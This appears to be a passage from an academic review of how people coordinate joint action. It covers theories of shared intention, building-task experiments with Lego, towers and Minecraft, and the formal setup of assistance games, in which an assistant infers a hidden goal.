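Commitments accumulate as the work goes on. When Ann and Burton arrived, they had agreed only to do something together in that room for an hour. Then they agreed to build the stand, then to attach the crosspiece, then to put in the pegs. The earlier commitments survive changes to the later ones. If Ann had objected to doing the pegs and persuaded Burton to do them, the two would still have been attaching the crosspiece. Peter, who built the same stand alone, also divided the job into parts and subparts, but he could change his mind about any of them without consulting anyone. Ann and Burton had to consult each other, much as two porters carrying a passenger in a sedan chair have to coordinate to put it down safely.

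Clark thinks this accumulation explains why people find it so hard to leave a joint activity, even a horrible one. His main example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a man ever stronger electric shocks as part of a memory test. By Clark's count, a volunteer about to punish a mistake on the fourteenth word pair has already entered 99 joint commitments, and refusing would wreck what he and the experimenter had done so far. In one standard version, 65% of volunteers went on to the maximum shock, compared with only 20% when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. Clark presumes that the telephone left less room for negotiation. But defying someone is also easier when he isn't in the room, so the comparison can't show that the commitments were responsible.

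### Entering, continuing and leaving

If people agree on their goals piece by piece, they both need to know which piece they are working on. Bangerter and Clark (2003), in *Navigating joint projects with dialogue*, argue that people use "okay" and "uh-huh" largely to keep track of this. Two people moving a pair of benches, for example, first agree to move them, then agree on which bench to start with, and then on who takes which end. They make a vertical transition when they enter or leave a project or one of its parts, and a horizontal one when they continue within it. Bangerter and Clark propose that English speakers mark vertical transitions with "okay" and "all right", because these words express consent to an arrangement, and horizontal ones with "uh-huh" and "yeah", which only acknowledge what the other person said.

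They tested the idea on recordings of people doing tasks with a clear structure. In one task, 16 pairs of students each built ten small Lego models that only one member of the pair, the director, had seen. The pairs said "okay" or "all right" when starting 75% of the models and when finishing 61%. Directors said 98% of the opening words, as expected, since only they knew what came next.

Who closes a project depends on who can tell that it is finished. In a version of the tangram task, the builder said 89% of the closing words, since anyone arranging 12 cards can see when none are left. In the Lego task, directors said between 45% and 65% of them, depending on whether they could see the model. A builder who has never seen the target can't know whether another block is coming, so even after the director has described every block, the builder may depend on the director to know that the goal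 has been reached.

The tangram pairs also came to use "okay" less and "uh-huh" more. When the figures were new, they ended 65% of the descriptions with "okay" and 5% with "uh-huh". By the sixth round, they ended 31% with "okay" and 19% with "uh-huh". According to Bangerter and Clark, placing a card was at first a project in its own right, with its own questions and answers, and later became a step in a longer project.

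They also found that British speakers said "okay" 80 times as often when describing routes on a map as in casual conversation. But the casual conversations date from 1961 to 1976 and involved mainly academics, while the map speakers were students in a 1991 study, and "okay" may have become more popular in the meantime. The change within the tangram task is better evidence, because the same people changed their words as the task became familiar.

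In another task, people came closer to working out a goal while explaining it. Eight students each planned railway shipments with a ninth, who played a computer assistant. The instructions gave an overall goal, such as getting a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 a.m., but no steps towards it. The students often fell silent to think, and "okay" was the word they or the assistant most often used to start talking again. One student settled on what she called "a good temporary plan". But the students had been given the goal and only had to work out how to reach it. People who don't yet know what they want are harder to study, because an experimenter needs a known goal to count errors against.

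### Agreeing on what counts as success

Partners who can see their target may still need to agree on what counts as reaching it. Roschelle and Teasley (1995), in *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*, followed two 15-year-olds, Gary and Sam, through a computer activity about motion. One window showed a moving ball. In the other, the boys set two arrows that controlled a particle's starting velocity and acceleration, and tried to make its motion "the same" as the ball's. Nobody told them what "the same" meant, and the program did not indicate when they had succeeded, so they had to settle the standard together.

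The boys built what Roschelle and Teasley call a joint problem space, which consists of shared knowledge of the goals, the current state of the problem, the available actions, and how these three relate. Partners build it through grounding and repair while they solve the problem.

In the boys' sixth task, the ball rose, slowed, and fell back. Sam saw that the arrows had to point in opposite directions, and Gary came to agree. After that, they pursued different goals. Sam tried one arrow length after another, while Gary wanted to know how to distinguish the effect of starting speed from that of acceleration. Each talked mainly to himself, and Gary eventually began to play with the microphone.

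They were working together again once Gary asked whether the particle was going up "too slow or too fast". Sam said "Too slow", and Gary told him to increase the initial speed. Together they had produced the rule that a particle rising too slowly needs a longer velocity arrow. Gary stated it, but Sam was already adjusting the arrow as Gary spoke, and Roschelle and Teasley decline to say whose idea it was.

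Near the end Gary said "Close enough". Sam wanted to make one more adjustment, and then both declared the result perfect. By then the speeds and accelerations matched exactly, but the particle still started about a centimetre too high. The boys had settled on a standard that ignored this difference. Roschelle and Teasley chose one of the most collaborative pairs they had studied, so the case is good evidence of how two people can settle a goal, but not of how often they do.

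### Is it one goal or two?

Two people can also have matching goals without pursuing them together. For example, strangers walking side by side down a crowded pavement each adjust to the other to avoid colliding. The philosopher Michael Bratman (2008) points out that their behaviour may well be in equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing course alone, and that all this may be common knowledge between them. Yet they aren't taking a walk together. Bratman and his main opponent, Margaret Gilbert, disagree about what else walking together requires.

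Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, thinks that ordinary individual intentions are enough if they connect in the right way. Applied to the block house, his conditions are these:

1. The director and the builder each intend that the two of them build the house.
2. Each intends that they do it partly because of the other's intention, so the director can't simply force the builder's hands into place.
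3. Each intends that they respond to each other along the way, and that their detailed plans mesh, or fit together.
4. Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open.

Bratman claims only that these conditions are sufficient, and that there may be other ways of acting together.

Bratman's third condition requires only that partners intend to end up with plans that mesh, even if their plans don't mesh yet. If the director wants a red roof and the builder is planning a blue one, this intention gives them a reason to bargain over the roof instead of each building half of it. Bratman also stresses that human plans are usually partial. People decide to visit a sister in Boston long before they decide how to get from the airport to her house. A builder can therefore intend that the two of them build whatever is on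 the director's plan without having seen it, and two people with a box of blocks can intend to build a house and leave the details for later. On this account, partners can share an intention from the start and fill it in as they work.

Suppose the builder walks off after the second row. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts from cases like this one. If José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops, Marta has a standing to rebuke him that a bystander lacks. José also can't just announce that he is going home, because he needs her agreement first. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing that they are ready to be committed together. (Clark uses the same term for the sum of two conditional commitments, whereas Gilbert means a single commitment that two people make together.) Because the director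 and the builder made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other carry on, unless they had a different understanding from the start, like acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue and know that either may stop at any time.

Bratman denies that such obligations are essential. A builder who walks off while still intending to build the house is irrational, but owes the director something only if there is a further reason, such as a promise. Bratman imagines a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand, a novelist who championed self-interest. They insist that they have no obligations to one another, yet they still play together. He also asks about people who commit torture together. Gilbert has a good answer to this case, because the obligations she has in mind aren't moral. Partners in a crime have the standing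 to make demands of each other, though they ought not to use it. The quartet is harder for her to explain. She could say that the players have a special understanding, like the walkers on Fifth Avenue, but then their meshing plans seem to explain most of how they play together.

The two theories also differ about partners who both secretly want to stop. If the director intends to pick a quarrel and the builder intends to complain of a sore wrist, each hoping to end the game, Gilbert would say that the house is still their collective goal. They fail Bratman's first condition, because neither intends that they build it. *Intuitions about joint commitment* quotes a similar case of Gilbert's, in which a hiker called Ned has given up on reaching the top of a hill but hasn't mentioned it. When someone asks how far they are going, his companion says that they intend to go to the top, and Gilbert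 holds that this is true. But it is just as natural to think that the companion is honestly mistaken.

Bratman better explains how the partners build the house, including why the builder would pass the director a block the director can't reach, while Gilbert better explains why partners argue when one of them leaves. Michael and Pacherie examine the suggestion that partners make commitments to reduce their uncertainty about each other, and find two difficulties. A commitment reassures people only if they find it credible, and they have many other ways of reducing uncertainty. For example, a director who can see the builder reaching for the next block has little need for a promise.

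### How little do partners need to share?

Much joint action happens too fast for people to work through their intentions about each other's intentions. In *Joint action*, Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) reviewed how people coordinate their movements and concluded that success depends on being able to share representations, predict what others will do, and combine the predicted effects of one's own and others' actions.

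Some evidence suggests that people represent a neighbour's task even when doing so doesn't help them. In one set of experiments, two people sat side by side and responded to different signals, with no need to coordinate. Their responses still showed a conflict when a signal called for action from both, as though each had the neighbour's task in mind too. In another experiment, two people steered a circle on a screen to keep it on a moving dot, one with a button for speeding up and the other with a button for slowing down. With practice they did as well as people working alone, but only if each button press made a sound, because they needed information about each other's timing.

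In *A minimal architecture for joint action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) asked how much of this partners could do without, and they gave shared representations a smaller role than the earlier review did. Under their formula, "ME + X", two people lifting a picnic basket into a car must each represent the goal, their own task, and the fact that doing this task alone won't achieve the goal. In the simplest cases, neither has to represent the other's task or even think of the other as having intentions. Chimpanzees can pull in a tray of food by tugging both ends of a rope at about the same time, and Vesper and colleagues suggest that each may simply wait until the rope goes tight. Partners can also make up for what they don't know about each other by exaggerating their movements or varying them less, which makes them easier to predict.

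Representing a partner's task usually helps, and Vesper and colleagues claim only that joint action can happen without it. This is plausible for two people lowering the roof of the block house into place, each watching one end. But the minimal account assumes that both people already have the goal, so it doesn't explain how the builder learned that there was to be a roof. Vesper and colleagues present it as a complement to theories of language and intention, which they consider better suited to long-term planning. The two kinds of theory fit together well, because partners who agree on a goal can leave a good deal to each other. Van der Wel, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *A joint action perspective on embodiment*, describe this as off-loading, in which each person represents their own contribution and only as much of the rest as coordination requires.

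### Two formal definitions

Researchers who wanted software agents to work in teams had to say exactly what a shared goal is. Philip Cohen, who ran the water-pump study, and Hector Levesque developed joint intention theory around 1990. Let *p* be the goal, say that the house stands finished, and let *q* be the partners' reason for wanting it. Partners have a joint persistent goal to achieve *p* if three things hold:

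1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it is impossible, or that *q* no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each has *p* as a weak goal.

The definition depends on the term "weak goal". In the ordinary case, a partner has *p* as a weak goal when they think *p* isn't true yet and want it to be. They also have it as a weak goal when they have privately concluded that *p* is true, impossible or pointless, and want everyone in the team to know that. A joint intention is a joint persistent goal of doing something together, with the partners mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

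If the builder discovers that there aren't enough red blocks for the roof, the builder may give up on it, but then has the goal of making the shortage known to the director. Ned, on the hill, has failed to do this. The duty is weaker than Gilbert's in that the builder has to inform the director but doesn't need the director's agreement. It is stricter in that the builder can't stop out of boredom unless *q* covers it. If mutual belief here means the whole infinite series, Halpern and Moses's proof applies to this duty too, though telling the director aloud is enough when both are at the same table.

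Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus included more of the plan in their definition. Their SharedPlans theory extended an earlier version that covered only activities made up directly of one-person actions. A group has a full SharedPlan when its members mutually believe that they all intend the group to succeed, agree on a recipe (a set of steps that together complete the job), and, for each step, have someone who intends to do it and can. Members intend *to* do their own steps and intend *that* the others succeed in theirs, which gives them a reason to help and to avoid getting in the way. They don't need to know one another's methods, so the director must believe that the builder can make a roof but doesn't have to know how.

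Most real plans are incomplete, and the theory allows for this. A partial SharedPlan may lack steps, or people to do them, as long as the group also has a plan for completing it. Two people with a box of blocks could have a partial SharedPlan as soon as they agreed to build a house and to discuss how to do it.

The accounts differ in what they require partners to communicate:

| Account | To start | To stop |
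|---|---|---|
| Clark | A proposal and a response, in words or gestures | Agreement that the project is over |
| Bratman | No particular message, but the intentions must be out in the open | Nothing, unless there is a promise or some other obligation |
| Gilbert | Open expressions of readiness from both | The partner's agreement |
| Vesper and colleagues | Nothing in the simplest cases | Nothing specified |
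| Cohen and Levesque | Whatever it takes to establish mutual belief about the goal | News that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless |
| Grosz and Kraus | Whatever it takes to establish mutual belief about the goal, the recipe so far and who does what | No separate rule, but intending that the others succeed gives a reason to tell them |

Both formal theories have trouble with a goal that the director works out while explaining it. If *p* includes a door in the middle, then a director who decides that the door belongs on the left has dropped one joint goal and needs to establish another, though the people at the table still see it as the same house. If *p* is only "a house the director likes", the goal stays the same when the door moves, but the builder can't tell whether they have achieved it without asking. A partial SharedPlan helps partners who don't yet know how to build their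 house, but it helps less when the director doesn't yet know which house to build.

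## What do people do when they build something together?

Researchers who study people building together usually show the director a finished target, hide it from the builder, and count the misplaced blocks at the end. This avoids the problem of a director who doesn't yet know what to build, so the researchers can concentrate on how two people reach an understanding while one of them is working with their hands.

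### Ten Lego models

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, put 76 students into 38 pairs of strangers. Each director had a model made of six to eight large Lego blocks, and each builder had dozens of loose blocks. The models didn't resemble familiar objects, so directors couldn't describe them simply by naming an object. Twenty-eight pairs worked together on ten models each. For half of these pairs, a low barrier kept the director from seeing the builder's blocks and hands. A higher barrier hid the partners' faces from each other during five of the ten models. The other ten directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders worked from the tapes later, pausing and rewinding as they liked.

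| | Director sees the blocks | Barrier hides the blocks | Director leaves a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build a model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds |
| Words per model, both partners together | 213 | 450 | – |
| Share of time spent checking | 5% | 21% | – |
| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |

Pairs whose director could not see the blocks took about twice as long and used about twice as many words, but made hardly any more mistakes. They seem to have kept the same grounding criterion and worked harder to meet it.

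The directors who left recordings could not make up for the missing partner in this way. They could study the model for as long as they wanted before speaking, and their builders spent longer on each model than the pairs who talked across the barrier. Still, the most accurate of these ten pairs did no better than the least accurate pair who could talk but not see the blocks. The instructions probably caused most of the errors. One builder got all ten models wrong using one director's tape, and when Clark and Krych played the same tape to a second builder, he got nine wrong. People who explain something aloud leave out details, such as which way a block faces, and normally their partner lets them know within seconds.

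To measure checking, Clark and Krych timed each block of the fourth model in two stages. The first ended when the block was in the right place, and the second when the director went on to the next one. One pair working with the barrier shows where the extra time went. David told Ben to put a blue block on the yellow ones farthest from him. Ben asked whether those were the ones closest to the green, then mentioned that the green one still wasn't attached, and David said "yeah" each time. In a pair without the barrier, Doris gave Betty the instruction for the same block, watched her put it in place, and moved on without Betty saying anything.

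Pairs were 8 seconds faster per model when they could see each other's faces, but that difference may well be due to chance. Builders spent 83% of their time looking at their own blocks, so they saw little of the director's face. They did look up when something seemed wrong. For example, Ken placed a block, heard nothing for more than a second, and looked up at Jane, who only then shook her head. Faces might matter more when partners are deciding whether to do something than where to put a block, but this experiment didn't test that.

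### A block held in the air

Clark and Krych also analyzed video of eight pairs without a barrier and found 332 moments when the builder's hands came to rest. Two-thirds of these were gestures that did not advance the model. In about 25% of the 332, the builder held up a block for the director to inspect, in effect asking "this one?" Clark and Krych call this exhibiting. Another 40% were poising, in which the builder held a block just above where they thought it belonged, in effect asking "here?" Builders hardly ever pointed with a finger.

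In one exchange, Susan was explaining that a block should cover only the last two of the raised dots on the block below. Tess was holding the block over a pair of dots before Susan had finished. "Not those two", Susan said. Tess moved it, and Susan said "not that two". Tess tried a third place while Susan was starting to say "but", then a fourth, and Susan said "yes those two". The four proposals took about four seconds, and each woman typically answered the other within half a second.

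Susan could not have planned that sentence in full, because half of it responds to movements Tess made after Susan began speaking. In Clark and Schaefer's account of ordinary talk, one person presents an utterance and the other then gives evidence of understanding it. In the building task, these two phases overlap. On average, builders began holding a block ready to place 0.6 seconds before the director finished describing where it went. Directors broke off mid-sentence at least 44 times to respond to what the builder's hands were doing, and they went back to finish the sentence only 36% of the time.

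The timing of an answer is also informative. If a director doesn't confirm a block the builder is holding in place within about a second, the builder tends to take the silence as a no. At one point Ted asked "like this?" with his block over one spot, then moved it towards another. Just before he got there, Sam said "yeah that end". Ted worked out from the timing that Sam meant the first spot, so he went back and attached the block there.

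Builders could also show that they did not know enough to continue by holding a block still or keeping it high above the model. The director responded to all 29 of these postponements with more information. A director could also rely more on what the builder did than on a spoken acknowledgement. When Helen asked for the green piece, Molly said "m-hm" but didn't reach for it, although it was right in front of her, so Helen described it again. Molly nodded and said "m-hm" a second time, but didn't move until after the next instruction. She had apparently understood all along, but Helen had no way to see that.

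The builders probably made these gestures for the directors to see, and not just as a by-product of building. When a barrier hid the director, builders handled the same blocks but never held one up for the director to see, and never accompanied a movement with "like this?"

Poising a block, or holding it in the air over a possible spot, also helps explain why people nod. Like a nod, it adds nothing to the house, but the builder gets an answer before committing to a position, and the director can stop describing as soon as the block is over the right spot.

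### From blocks to towers

Each of these models was new to the pair. When the same structures come back, partners can reuse what they worked out the first time, as the tangram pairs did with "the ice skater". McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, looked for the same effect in building, in an online study of 49 pairs. Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same experiment in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*. They cite the earlier paper for it and give the identical figure for how far the pairs' vocabularies drifted apart, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

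The 49 pairs worked on screen. In each trial, the director saw two towers side by side, each made of two upright and two flat domino-shaped blocks, and typed instructions of up to 100 characters. The director could see each block immediately after the builder placed it. The builder could not write back or move a block once it was placed. At the end of each trial, both saw where the result differed from the target. The trials used only three different towers, and each combination of two came up four times, for 12 trials in total.

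Accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.88 in the first round (roughly one block out of place) to 0.98 in the fourth. Instructions became about 11 words shorter with each round. One director began with "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" and later wrote "upside down U". Words such as "block" and "horizontal" became rarer, while "C", "L" and "tall" became more common.

The change was large but incomplete. Directors' references to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, and their references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. With two towers of four blocks each, those averages are about what one would expect if directors named one tower and described the other block by block. But they can't distinguish that from half of the directors naming both towers and the rest naming neither.

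The pairs' vocabularies diverged between the first round and the last. Nearly everyone starts with the ordinary words for blocks and directions, but a tower can have many workable names, and each pair needs only one. Shorter messages may explain part of the measured divergence, since small samples of words differ more by chance than large ones. But the pairs did use different names, so the divergence is unlikely to be all chance.

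The names caught on even though builders couldn't say "okay". In the tangram experiment, partners accepted a name by talking about it. Here the director had to judge from the blocks alone whether "long C" had worked, and for most pairs that was apparently enough. But Maeda and colleagues excluded 24 of their 73 pairs, some for building too inaccurately and others because they reported being confused or not fluent in English. The remaining pairs did improve, but the excluded third probably includes those whose instructions failed most badly.

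McCarthy and colleagues explain the shorter instructions with a computer model of convention learning, in which the director weighs the brevity of a new name against the risk that the builder won't know it.

Maeda and colleagues then ran a second experiment with new participants, real Lego blocks and hand gestures. The partners in each of the 20 pairs sat in separate rooms and wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer images on the wearer's surroundings. The director saw a virtual tower of three blocks and recorded a message in speech and gesture. The builder played the message back, saw the director's hands hovering over the real table, and built the tower. A camera sent the director a photograph after each step. Three towers appeared four times each, in a new position and orientation each time.

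The rate of correct towers rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the last, and the messages became shorter. In the first round, directors typically described the tower block by block and named the whole only near the end. In later rounds, they used the name early. So most directors first got the builder to the right blocks and then named something both could be expected to recognize, rather than starting by defining a term.

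Directors sometimes chose names the researchers hadn't expected. The researchers had thought of one tower as a tree, but directors said "tree" only four times in the whole experiment and preferred "T" or "cross". Some called the C-shaped tower an "alligator" or "crocodile". The builders' actions changed along with the directors' words. In the first round, 19 of the 20 builders put the blocks on the grid one at a time. By the last round, 11 assembled the whole tower first and then set it down, as if it had become a single object.

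Directors shortened some parts of their instructions but came to give the tower's position more fully. When they first named a whole tower, they mostly left out its position, presumably because they had just given it block by block. By the last round, the builder knew the tower but not where it went this time, and many directors gave the position both in words and with their hands. They put some of the effort they saved on common ground into describing what was new. The evidence is strongest for position; descriptions of which way the tower faced changed in a similar way, but that change could be due to chance. The finer details need confirmation because the study had only 20 pairs and the researchers agreed on the gesture labels by discussion instead of coding them independently.

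### Three directors and one builder

With one director and one builder, the common ground is whatever the two share. In a larger group, two members may agree on something that a third has missed or doubts. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, designed a task to create this situation. Three directors each receive a picture of one side of the same Lego structure, without being told which side, and a fourth person builds, so nobody has seen the whole structure. If one director sees a red block where another sees a green one, somebody may have made a mistake, or they may be looking at different sides. The group finishes when all three directors agree that the structure fits their pictures.

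Zhu and colleagues recorded 33 groups and have analysed ten in detail. Nine built the structure correctly, taking about seven minutes on average. The tenth failed after 54 minutes and 1,399 utterances, compared with an average of 190 utterances in the other nine. Pairs in the tangram and tower experiments needed fewer words as their common ground grew, whereas this group kept talking because it had so little common ground.

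To track the common ground, two annotators marked what each person seemed to accept, doubt or reject about the position of each block. A program then applied three rules: people believe what they see, what they act on and what they say. Whenever at least two members accepted the same claim, the program entered it as common ground for those members. If one of them expressed a doubt, the program removed that person from the entry, and if somebody rejected the claim, it deleted the entry.

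Each entry records who shares it, which a single list of shared facts would miss. But two people who accept a claim at the same time don't necessarily have it in common, just as Fred and Barney didn't have the news of Betty's visit in common. People around an open table usually notice each other agreeing, so the rule is a reasonable approximation, though it will fail when three directors are talking at once.

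Zhu and colleagues compared the program's list with the structure each group built, using a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The finished structures of the nine successful groups scored only 0.37 on average. Either the rules miss much of what people silently accept, or groups build a good deal that no two members have openly agreed on, but the scores don't show which.

The researchers also gave the annotations to two small open language models and GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 as a backup, and asked them for the structure and the common ground. All of these models are well behind the systems of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. For one group, both the program and the best language model recovered about 90% of the finished structure, yet no model's list of shared beliefs overlapped with the program's by more than 0.43. An observer can know what has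 been built without knowing who has agreed to it. But there was no independent record of what the group shared, so a low score doesn't show whether the model or the program was wrong.

Two of the language models matched the program perfectly on the group that failed. This was easy because the group's confusion had left it with almost no common ground, so a nearly empty list was correct.

### Asking and trying in Minecraft

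The largest collection of building conversations comes from the video game Minecraft. *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) describes 509 games in which 40 volunteers typed 15,926 messages and built copies of 150 target structures of 6 to 68 blocks. The director could watch the builder and move around the structure but not touch it. Unlike the builders in the online tower study, these builders could type back and remove blocks they had placed. They wrote about eight messages per game, most of them only two or three words long, compared with the director's 22.

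Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022), in *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, sorted all 4,904 of the builders' messages by purpose. About 24% were requests for clarification, such as "What color?" or "What are we building?" Another 21% asked the director to check something the builder had already done, and 26% showed that the builder had understood. Thompson, Hunter and Asher (2024), in *Discourse Structure for the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus*, labelled 541 games, including some practice rounds, and found 960 clarification questions and 999 requests for confirmation. The two teams used different categories. Shi and colleagues, for instance, also count "What's next?" as a request for clarification. Without such questions about the task as a whole, their counts are 914 requests for clarification and 1,021 for confirmation, close to those of Thompson and colleagues.

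At an average of eight and a half minutes per game, that makes about one clarification question every five minutes. In the informal conversations that Dingemanse and colleagues recorded, listeners started a repair every 1.4 minutes. Typing is slower than talking, and the two counts don't cover quite the same things, but instead of asking, the builders could also try something and see what the director said.

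Thompson and colleagues describe a typical case. The director asks for a blue block in a certain position. The builder doesn't fully understand, but places a blue block and then a purple one anyway and asks "like that?" The director replies "not quite" and explains, and the builder fixes it. Nearly all of the 999 requests for confirmation followed an action in this way. The games also contain 2,160 corrections, but one message corrected another in only 230 of them. In the rest, a message corrected one of the builder's actions, or the builder revised an earlier action.

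Ambiguous wording rarely prompted questions. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined 100 of the dialogues, 77% of which contain at least one clarification question. Of the 40 places they looked at where a word or phrase could refer to more than one thing, only one was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. Many of these ambiguities were harmless. For example, if the director says "that's perfect", it hardly matters exactly what "that" covers. Builders asked instead about things the director had left out, such as the colour of a block or the direction of a row.

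Some ambiguities did cause trouble. In one game, the director mentioned "the previous one", the builder guessed which block that was, and the director had to write "not the one you just placed". In another, a builder told to do "the same thing on the other side" ended up rebuilding a large part of the structure. Narayan-Chen and colleagues also describe misunderstandings in which the builder misplaced several blocks in a row before the director stepped in.

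Guessing still makes sense if the builder is usually right and can easily undo a mistake. It fits the principle of least collaborative effort, because a misplaced block takes one click to undo and shows the director exactly what the builder thought. A question requires both partners to type, and the director may not see what prompted it. Repairs take a lot of work only if the director is slow to object and the builder keeps building in the meantime.

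Players also agreed on names, sometimes explicitly. One director announced that a certain shape would be an "r-window" "from here on out", the builder typed "okay", and the director started using the word in instructions. One builder suggested calling some shapes "donuts" in future. Other players asked for a staircase without first agreeing on the name.

These 509 games are weaker evidence than 509 independent games would be, because the same 40 people played them, often several times. The researchers also encouraged directors to let the builder respond or act before continuing. This may have prevented some misunderstandings, and it gave builders regular chances to try something out.

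### A target chosen in advance

In all of these tasks, the researchers chose the target before the partners began. The three-director puzzle comes closest to an exception, because the group has to piece the goal together. But the directors are reconstructing a structure that a computer has already generated, and they can't choose a different one. In any of these experiments, a director who changed their mind about where the door should go would have made an error.

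The partners did choose smaller things, including names, the order of the blocks and how many instructions to give at once. One Minecraft builder wrote "I think I know what you want. Let me try", and others kept building without being asked. These were proposals of a sort, but they were guesses about the director's goal, which the director could check against the target. When Ann altered one of Burton's proposals while they were assembling the television stand, neither of them had a picture that showed who was right.

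These findings are also limited because most of the builders could move a misplaced block in a second, and their readiness to act first and ask afterwards may depend on that. Someone about to pour concrete would presumably ask first. The online tower study made blocks permanent, but its builders couldn't ask anything, so it doesn't show whether people who can ask would do so before placing a block they can't move.

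These experiments are useful for comparison with assistance games because their fixed target puts people in nearly the situation that the model describes. We can learn much less from them about two people with a box of blocks who don't yet know what they want to build.

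## What must the two players already share in an assistance game?

An assistance game also begins with a target that only one partner can see. But the people in the building experiments already had a language, some experience of blocks and a sense of what strangers usually mean. A mathematical model has to define everything its players can rely on, so we can check exactly what they share before the first move.

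### The game, symbol by symbol

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game with eight components.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the block house |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Every arrangement of blocks on the table |
| *A*<sup>H</sup> | The human's possible actions | Putting down a block, pointing, doing nothing |
| *A*<sup>R</sup> | The assistant's possible actions | Placing or removing a block, doing nothing |
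| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How likely the wall is to stand or topple after both have moved |
| Θ | The set of possible goal parameters θ | Every plan the director might have |
| *R* | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | One point for a correct block, minus one for a wrong one |
| *P*<sub>0</sub> | The probability of each combination of starting state and θ | How likely each plan is before the director looks |
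| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | At 0.9, a correct block ten turns from now is worth about a third of one placed now |

Play goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting arrangement and a plan according to *P*<sub>0</sub>. The director sees the plan and the builder doesn't, but both know *P*<sub>0</sub>.
2. Both look at the blocks and choose their actions at the same time.
3. Each sees what the other did, and the pair earns its reward.
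4. The blocks end up in a new arrangement according to *T*, and the players return to step 2.

The builder earns points but can't see the score, because otherwise it could put a block anywhere and see whether it was right. In the formal definition, the assistant's policy can use only past states and actions, while the director's policy can also use θ.

The players want the pair of policies with the highest value of

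E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>H</sup>, *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>R</sup>; θ) ],

which is the total discounted reward, averaged over all the plans the director might have and everything chance might do. Later versions change the details. In Lazarski and Fisac's game, for example, the human moves first in each round and the assistant sees that move before choosing its own.

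The idea of an assistant that infers a hidden goal is older. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the assistant sees the world and everything the person does but doesn't know which of a finite set of goals the person has. In one application, a computer user clicks through folders to find a file, and the assistant guesses the destination and offers shortcuts.

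The person in that model follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state and the goal. The rule doesn't have to be a good one, and it never takes the assistant into account, so the person wouldn't click on a folder just to give the assistant a hint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the earlier model as a special case of their own. In their model, the person is a second player who can choose an action partly to inform the assistant.

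### One decision-maker in place of two

Problems with two cooperating decision-makers are usually much harder to solve than problems with one. If each partner sees things the other doesn't, each must account for everything the other may have seen. Computer scientists call such a problem a Dec-POMDP, and general methods for solving one take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

An assistance game is easier because the partners see the same blocks and the same moves. The plan is the only thing that just one of them knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact in their Theorem 1. The proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator, a technique from earlier work on decentralised control.

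The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not the plan. On each turn, it gives the builder an action and the director a rule, such as "lay a thick block if the plan has two storeys and a thin block if it has one". The director checks the plan and lays a thick block. Since the coordinator wrote the rule, it can conclude that the house has two storeys. If the rule had been to lay a thick block in either case, the coordinator would have learned nothing from the same move.

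The coordinator is a single agent who can't see part of the situation, so its problem is a POMDP. According to Theorem 1, every assistance game has a matching POMDP with |*S*| · |Θ| hidden states, in which the coordinator can get as much reward as any pair of policies could in the game. With 1,000 arrangements of blocks and 20 plans, the POMDP has 20,000 hidden states.

The number would grow quickly if the builder had private observations too. Suppose only the builder can feel whether a block is loose. After ten blocks there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible records of what the builder has felt, and the coordinator would have to consider each one with every arrangement and plan.

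The theorem implies that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, except that the director's policy also depends on θ. Earlier events matter only through their effect on the blocks and on the assistant's current belief. The director can calculate that belief too, so a nod from the assistant would give the director no new information.

The coordinator's problem is still very large. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) notes that a rule for the human must include an action for every possible goal, which gives the coordinator |*A*<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> · |*A*<sup>R</sup>| choices on each turn. In the paper's main example, a human and a robot cook together, and on each turn each can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes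 the coordinator has 64 choices, and with ten it has about four million.

Malik and colleagues avoided searching through all these rules. The human knows the goal, so an algorithm that has already planned the robot's response to each human action can calculate the human's best action directly. In a small version with two ingredients and three recipes, this reduced the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The speedup depends on the human being able to foresee how the robot will respond.

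Real partners have no coordinator, so they could match a coordinator's results only by coordinating perfectly before the human sees θ. The timing matters because afterwards the director could just describe the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players to follow a set policy, though they think the solution might help train people to be better teachers. They leave to future research the question of how two independent players arrive at policies that suit each other.

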